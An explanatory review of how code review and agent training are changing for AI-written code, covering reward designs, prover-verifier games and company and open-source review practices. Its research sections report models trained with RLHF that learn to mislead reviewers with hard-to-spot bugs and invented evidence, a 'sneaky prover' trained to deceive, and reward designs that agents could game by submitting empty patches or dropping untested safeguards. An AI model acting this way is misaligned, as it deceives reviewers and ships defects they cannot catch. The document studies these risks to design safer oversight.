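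Luo and colleagues also tried Ke and colleagues' method and a similar one, AdaPatcher, on repository tasks. Both solved fewer tasks than any of the four systems whose patches RECAP shortened. Luo and colleagues conclude that function-level methods don't transfer, but the comparison favored RECAP, which started from a finished patch, often by a much larger model, while the other two had to write their own. A fairer test would train a strong coding agent on repositories with the edit-aware reward, which none of these four studies did.

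Goel and colleagues suggest stripping agents' training examples of code that the tests don't need. Anyone who does this should also use the researchers' stricter check of the program's behaviour, or the agent could learn to leave out useful safeguards that the tests don't cover.

### Training for answers that people can check

A small change can still be hard to understand. At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained models to write solutions that are easier to check, which they call *legible* (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). They used school maths problems with known answers. When they rewarded the models only for correct answers, the solutions became hard for people to evaluate in limited time.

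Their alternative is a game with three roles. A *helpful prover* tries to write correct solutions that look convincing. A *sneaky prover* tries to write wrong solutions that look just as convincing. A *verifier*, which is a smaller model, tries to tell them apart. One model plays both provers, and its prompt says which role to take. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to predict which solutions are correct, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds.
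2. The provers practise against the new verifier. The helpful prover earns more for a correct solution that the verifier finds convincing, and the sneaky prover earns more for a convincing wrong one.

A prover that does its assigned job always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, so the helpful prover can't gain by making a wrong answer persuasive.

Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, even though the checker in training was a model. But they judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately, having had none of the verifier's training against that prover. The method therefore seems to help people check a model trained to give correct solutions, but it also produces a model that is better at deceiving them.

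#### Separating the solution from its presentation

Training for legibility reduced accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model Kirchner and colleagues trained solved 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct.

Kim and Lee avoided this loss by first training a *solver* for correctness, then training a *translator* to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that a verifier could check, without changing the answers.

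| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, as in the original game | 22.3% |

The translator preserved the solver's wrong answers too. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, so the result shows only that the method preserves accuracy.

This division of work would suit code review well. One agent could write the code, and another could split, order and explain the change without altering the final version. A program could confirm that the final code was unchanged, which is easier than checking that a rewritten maths solution is faithful. But neither experiment involved code changes, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people can misjudge even a check they were told to make. A presentation that suits a model might still confuse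 a human reviewer.

### Training on human approval

Rewarding whatever people approve can make a model's mistakes harder to catch, though it may seem a simpler way to make changes reviewable. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model usually learns from automated scores that imitate people's judgments.

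In their programming experiment, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a model to imitate them. They noticed that people checking a program usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward agreed with people's judgments almost as well as people agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

Ten students with programming experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. They approved the programs written after training 14.3 percentage points more often, although these were hardly more likely to be correct. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that the model got wrong both times, they approved the wrong program 18.3 points more often after training.

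The trained model wrote less readable programs and made fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. Its remaining bugs were in places that simple tests didn't reach. The reward was in effect a test result, so the experiment also shows that rewarding a model only for passing a few weak tests can teach it to write bugs that reviewers miss, even if nobody rewards approval.

The researchers also trained models to answer questions about long texts, using rewards that imitated human judgment. Training with one such reward raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 41.0% to 65.1%. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that with a reward based on general preferences between chatbot answers, approval rose 9.4 points while accuracy fell 1.8 points.

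*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar problem in the wording of answers. Training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In one benchmark, the training also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that are true but misleading. An agent could use all four in a pull request description.

Kirchner and colleagues also rewarded their helpful prover for being convincing, but only when its answer was correct, whereas Wen and colleagues' models could earn a reward for answers that only looked right. Anyone who adds reviewers' opinions to an agent's reward therefore needs a separate, thorough check of whether the code works.

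### An illustrative reward

The following reward is an invented example, not a published recipe. It combines the test result with the unneeded share of the code, which is 1 minus necessity precision:

reward = test result × (1 − half the unneeded share)

The test result is 1 or 0.

| Patch | Test result | Necessity precision | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 1 | 0.9 | 1 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.95 |
| Sprawling | 1 | 0.6 | 1 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.80 |
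| Empty | 0 | No code, so nothing unneeded | 0 × 1 = 0 |

Multiplying the two parts ensures that an empty patch scores 0. If we added them, it would score 0 + 1 = 1. On a task that the agent couldn't yet solve, it would then outscore any failed attempt that included an unneeded edit, so the agent would learn to submit empty patches.

A passing patch also always gets a higher reward than a failing one, because its reward can't fall below 0.5. With the reward Zhu and colleagues use, a correct repair can score lower than a failed one. For example, a correct repair with an excess edit distance of 0.4 gets 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, while a failed repair gets −0.2.

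*CROCODIL* (2026) describes a reward that multiplies the test result by a score for how similar the new code is to the old. Unlike necessity precision, the similarity score penalises a large change even when the task requires all of it.

The illustrative reward works only if the tests fail before the change. In a refactoring task, the tests should pass before and after, so an empty patch would earn 1, while a good refactoring would earn about 0.5 because the tests pass without any of it.

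Tests can also miss useful code. The earlier to-do list patch, with eight needed blocks out of ten, would earn a reward of 0.90. Deleting its code for damaged save files would raise the reward to 0.94, because eight of the remaining nine blocks would be needed. More thorough tests would reduce this problem.

GRPO can make this problem worse by magnifying small differences in reward. Suppose four attempts all pass, two with a reward of 0.95 and two with 0.80. Dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of +0.87 and −0.87, the same as for passing and failing attempts in the first example. Within that group, a small difference in tidiness would affect training as strongly as the difference between working and broken code. A team could avoid this by not dividing by the standard deviation when every attempt passes.

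#### A penalty on lines

Penalizing each changed line is easier than measuring whether changes are necessary, but it would discourage useful tests. Suppose a passing patch earns a reward of 1, minus 0.005 for each changed line. A 20-line fix would earn 0.90, but adding 30 lines of tests would reduce that to 0.75. The agent would learn to leave out tests, even though agents' tests catch many bugs. Goel and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding test files from their measure of necessity.

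Line counts are also a poor guide to which patch people prefer. Yang and colleagues asked three people to choose the more reasonable of two passing patches. When measures of size disagreed, the number of changed lines matched their choices little better than chance, while the number of changed characters matched them much better.

#### A reward for approval

Now suppose an agent learns to write descriptions for 100 changes, half of which have a serious defect. A persuasive description makes every change sound finished. A clear one tells the reviewer where a mistake would matter and what the agent hasn't checked. These figures are invented:

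| | Persuasive description | Clear description |
|---|---|---|
| Sound changes approved | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Defective changes approved | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Total approvals | 80 | 60 |
| Correct decisions | 60 | 80 |

Rewarding the model when reviewers approve its change would favour the persuasive description, even though all the extra approvals it gets are mistakes, while rewarding the model when reviewers decide correctly would favour the clear description.

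Like a timed review, this reward needs code changes with known defects, and the code must stay the same while the agent learns to present it. Small models could replace human reviewers for most of the training, and people could do timed reviews as the final test.

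## How companies and open-source projects have changed review

Companies and open-source projects have had to change how they review code without waiting for experiments. Their accounts explain what they changed and why, and a few report what happened afterward. But none of the accounts includes a comparison group, so better models or a different mix of work could explain any improvement.

### Size rules that predate agents

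Google's *Small CLs*, a public guide for programmers, recommends making each changelist one self-contained change. About 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 is usually too large, but reviewers decide what is too large and may reject a change for its size alone. A 200-line change might be fine in one file but too large if spread across 50 files. Chromium's *CL tips* suggests staying under 500 lines including tests, but says 200 lines of program code with 600 lines of tests might be fine.

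Google advises developers to plan how to split their work into small changes before they start coding. Suppose a calculator app needs multiplication and division, and each requires work on the data model, service, API and client. A developer can split this horizontally, with one change per layer, or vertically, with one per operation. Doing both gives eight small changes. Google also advises keeping tests with the code they test and putting large refactorings in their own changes.

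The Linux kernel requires every patch to leave a working kernel. Its documentation page *Posting patches* also tells developers to divide the finished change in a way that makes sense to readers, instead of submitting the steps they took. It warns against splitting a change into too many patches, and mentions a developer who annoyed the mailing list by sending 500 patches for a single file.

The Linux kernel guide *Submitting patches* asks contributors to put a change to an interface and a new driver that uses it in separate patches. In the to-do list, this rule would put `move_task` and the call with the swapped positions in different patches. Patches in a kernel series arrive together in one email thread, so a reviewer can still compare them. If an agent followed the rule but sent each patch to a different reviewer, neither reviewer would have both patches to compare.

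### GitHub's stacks for agents

GitHub now offers agents a *skill*, a set of instructions they can load, for building stacked pull requests, which are still in public preview.

In the product search example, GitHub assigns the layers to specialised agents and runs automated checks on each. GitHub tells reviewers to read the stack from the top down to learn its goal, then review it from the bottom up. When someone fixes a lower layer, every layer above it needs updating. An agent, the command-line tool or a button on the website can do this, but the button produces unsigned commits and records whoever clicked it as the committer.

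Parts of these examples could make defects harder to find. The instructions for adding user login put the tests in the fourth layer, so people reviewing the first three wouldn't see them. Google's rule of keeping tests with their code seems better. The search example also assigns layers to different reviewers so that the owner of the user interface doesn't have to check the data flow. That saves reading time, but someone still has to check that the layers work together. GitHub's pages don't include figures for review time or defects found.

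### Grouping a large diff by concept

Salesforce leaves a large pull request whole but changes how reviewers see it. Appajodu and Boyapati report in *Scaling Code Reviews* that AI tools increased the company's code volume by about 30%, and that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Review delays grew, but review time for the largest pull requests levelled off or fell. They concluded that reviewers were no longer engaging properly with those changes. That is plausible, though large changes may also have contained more repetitive edits that needed little reading.

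The company's tool, Prizm, works in stages:

1. It divides the diff into pieces while trying to keep files, functions and modules intact.
2. It sorts the pieces into broad concepts, such as a change to how users log in.
3. It combines groups that depend on each other, share files or have similar purposes.
4. It puts the groups and a summary in the pull request's description, and possible problems in comments on the code.

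For the to-do list, this kind of grouping could put `move_task` beside its call, as Baum and colleagues' ordering theory recommends, while keeping both in the same pull request. A bad grouping could still separate them within it. Good groupings helped the students in Tao and Kim's study understand changes, but Salesforce hasn't reported whether reviewers find more defects with Prizm.

### Less human review at Anthropic

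Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day in September. The September figure may be a peak. A chart that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* shows 30,401 merged changes on 9 September but about 17,000 a day earlier that month, which would be about seven times the May average. Even at the lower rate, reviewing each change for five minutes would take about 177 people working eight-hour days.

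A team of seven built Scion, a version control system that replaced Git in Anthropic's main repository within five months. The company also built a review tool called Antique. Anthropic's account of Scion is about infrastructure, so it isn't evidence that review still catches mistakes. The company does report that AI reviewers told to look for flaws could be "myopic", and that engineers had to stop Claude from over-engineering the system to address hypothetical concerns. Such reviews could lead to unneeded code in a change.

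#### The Claude Code team

The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works in a separate repository and has published more about its review process. According to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026), Claude tests and reviews each change before anyone opens a pull request. After further automated checks, a classifier decides whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two people. The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author.

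The Claude Code team reduced human review gradually. Cat Wu, a member of the team, told Willison (2026) in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* that people once reviewed everything. Over more than six months, the team stopped requiring human review for files where automated review seemed to catch every issue. Designated owners still manually review critical changes to the core of the product. When a pull request causes an incident, the team adds it to the tests for its AI reviewer, so these tests can only include problems that somebody has noticed.

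From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. If the number exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more pull requests in total (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The lower rate is encouraging, but Anthropic also released new models during those months, which may have written better code. The team can also switch off some faulty features without reverting them, so the revert rate leaves out some failures.

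paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, objects that every AI reviewer in this process is Claude, so they may all miss the same bugs. In paddo's own projects, models from other companies reviewed changes after Claude had, and 29 of 51 reviews found a serious bug. Twelve of the 29 came from one pull request, and some of the bugs may have been added after Claude's review. A second review by Claude might also have found some of them. The numbers support trying a different model but don't show how much it helps.

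### Whether people should read every change

Rootly, which makes software for managing outages, required small pull requests for two years. *Why we got rid of our small-PR rule* explains that the company dropped the rule after AI began writing most of its code. When Rootly asked agents for stacked pull requests, the pull requests referred to code that wasn't in the branch below, and comments on one often depended on decisions in another. The missing code suggests that the agents ordered the stacks badly. GitHub's instructions should prevent that, but decisions that span several layers are harder to deal with.

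Other developers have had better experiences with stacks. In *Parallel Agents ❤️ Sapling*, ezyang (2026) describes enjoying a workflow with three parallel streams of agent work in one stack. However, ezyang is describing how an author manages the work, while Rootly complained about reviewing it.

Rootly now labels each pull request by the damage a bug could do. A 3,000-line change can be low-risk if it doesn't alter the database or anything other teams rely on and is behind a *feature flag*, a switch that turns code on or off without a new release. A 12-line change to the index of a table with 50 million rows is high-risk. People skim the low-risk changes and read the high-risk ones closely. InfoQ's *Rootly Drops Small PR Rule as Agentic AI Changes Code Review Economics* reports that Rewind, a backup provider, has adopted the same approach.

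#### The case for checking during release

Rootly turns a new feature on for its own team, then a few customers, then 10% of them, then everyone. Its best argument for releasing gradually is that many harmful bugs aren't visible in the diff. For example, a reviewer can read every line of a new search feature without realising that it will be too slow on a large customer's data. A gradual release can reveal the problem while it affects few people.

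Gradual rollout behind a feature flag works less well for rare or silent failures. If a bug affects one customer in 10,000 and a company turns the feature on for 2,000, the chance that at least one of them encounters it is only 18% (1 − 0.9999^2,000). A security hole may cause no complaints until someone exploits it. Switching off a flag also can't restore deleted data, and Rootly acknowledges that such changes need a real plan for undoing them.

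The flags can fail too. *Stop trying to review AI's code faster* (Rousseau, 2026) describes an agent that moved Rootly's flags to a new provider and flipped the wrong one. This broke a feature in staging, where the company tests its software, and nobody noticed for hours. Rootly also gives the example of a flag that controls a feature's normal operation but not its error handling. Some of the new code then runs even when the flag is off, so someone has to read at least that part of the change.

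The Linux kernel documentation discourages adding code that stays inactive until the last patch in a series, because `git bisect` will then identify the patch that activated the code instead of the one that introduced the bug. A large feature behind a flag can have the same problem.

#### The case for understanding the code

Review also helps a team understand its own code, which Wang lists as one of review's two jobs. Yet the Claude Code team claims that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). That is probably true of most large programs, but it becomes a bigger problem if there are parts that nobody understands.

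The best argument for reading low-risk changes is that it prepares people to judge risky ones. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, people who already knew the code did most of the reviews. If people read only high-risk changes, fewer of them will know the code when they have to review one, and a team can't tell from a low revert rate whether this has happened.

*Running an AI-native engineering org* (Fung, 2026) recommends asking Claude to explain unfamiliar code first, instead of looking for the person who changed it. That may be faster, but agents' accounts of their work are sometimes wrong, so somebody still has to be able to check them. Rootly requires a person to write the purpose and scope of each AI-written change, because the agent may not know the business reason for it.

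Requiring people to read everything fails when there is too much to read. Reviewers may keep approving changes without understanding them, as Salesforce suspected its reviewers were doing. Even careful readers miss problems that appear only with real data or heavy use.

#### Combining size and risk

Rootly is right that size doesn't measure potential damage, but size still affects whether a reviewer will find a bug. The expected harm is the chance that the reviewer misses the bug multiplied by the damage it does. In the jEdit experiment, reviewers missed 41% of the defects in the small change and 65% in the large ones. Suppose a missed bug takes 100 hours to repair, or ten if a flag limits the damage:

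| | Large change | Small change | Saved by the smaller size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | 65 hours | 41 hours | 24 hours |
| Behind a flag | 6.5 hours | 4.1 hours | 2.4 hours |

Splitting a well-contained feature may therefore take more time than it saves, while keeping a dangerous change small is worth much more effort. The example assumes that a large change, once split, is as easy to review as one that was small to begin with, which no experiment has shown. Rootly hasn't published figures on incidents before and after it dropped its rule.

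### Open-source projects that restrict pull requests

Companies mostly review changes from their own staff, but open-source projects also receive them from strangers. Patrick Debois, a prominent figure in software operations, argues in InfoQ's report that pull requests are better suited to open source, where contributors have to earn trust, than to teams that already share goals. Yet some open-source projects are no longer accepting pull requests from outsiders.

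Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents about changes to pull requests, published between October 2025 and October 2026. Of the 44 that took a position, 12 supported restricting who can submit pull requests, and seven of those were policies that projects had already adopted. This was the most commonly adopted response. The projects' rules vary:

- Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from people whom no maintainer has vouched for.
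- Ladybird, a web browser, accepts code only from its maintainers.
- OpenAI's Codex repository accepts no outside code.
- Rust, a programming language, accepts AI-written changes only if contributors disclose the use of AI and arrange them in advance, and the changes are noncritical and well tested.
- LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval.

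Ghostty's maintainers say that the effort of writing a contribution used to discourage poor ones, and that agents have removed this barrier. Concerns about what projects can expect from contributors appeared in all nine of the maintainers' documents in the review, and concerns about accountability appeared in seven.

Contributors can also leave maintainers with code that needs more work. In *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, a discussion on the forum of the software company Modular, one contributor points out that outsiders are "off the hook" once their code is merged. The contributor also warns that agents make it easy to raise a contributor score by submitting many small commits. A project that wants smaller changes therefore shouldn't reward people for how many they submit.

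Restrictions reduce how much maintainers have to read, but they also keep out good work from unknown contributors. Treude and Baltes warn that newcomers may lose a way to learn and to show what they can do. They propose comparing projects that introduced restrictions with similar projects that didn't, which could show how much this happens.

#### What replaced pull requests

Only Zed, which makes a code editor, reported using a replacement for pull requests. Its tool, Delta, lets developers write, review and merge code within conversations with agents. A reviewer can open a side conversation, ask the agent to explain or revise part of the change, and attach comments to the code. By 16 September 2026, 33 people had used Delta to make 570 changes to its own code. This shows that the tool is usable, but not that reviewers catch as many defects with it as they do with pull requests. Zed still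 accepts pull requests for its editor.

Two developers have suggested letting outsiders submit prompts instead of code. One of them, Alejandro Revilla, who founded the payment software project jPOS, proposes that maintainers refine the prompts and generate the code themselves. Maintainers would have more control over the code's size and structure but would still have to check it. Neither reported a project that works this way.
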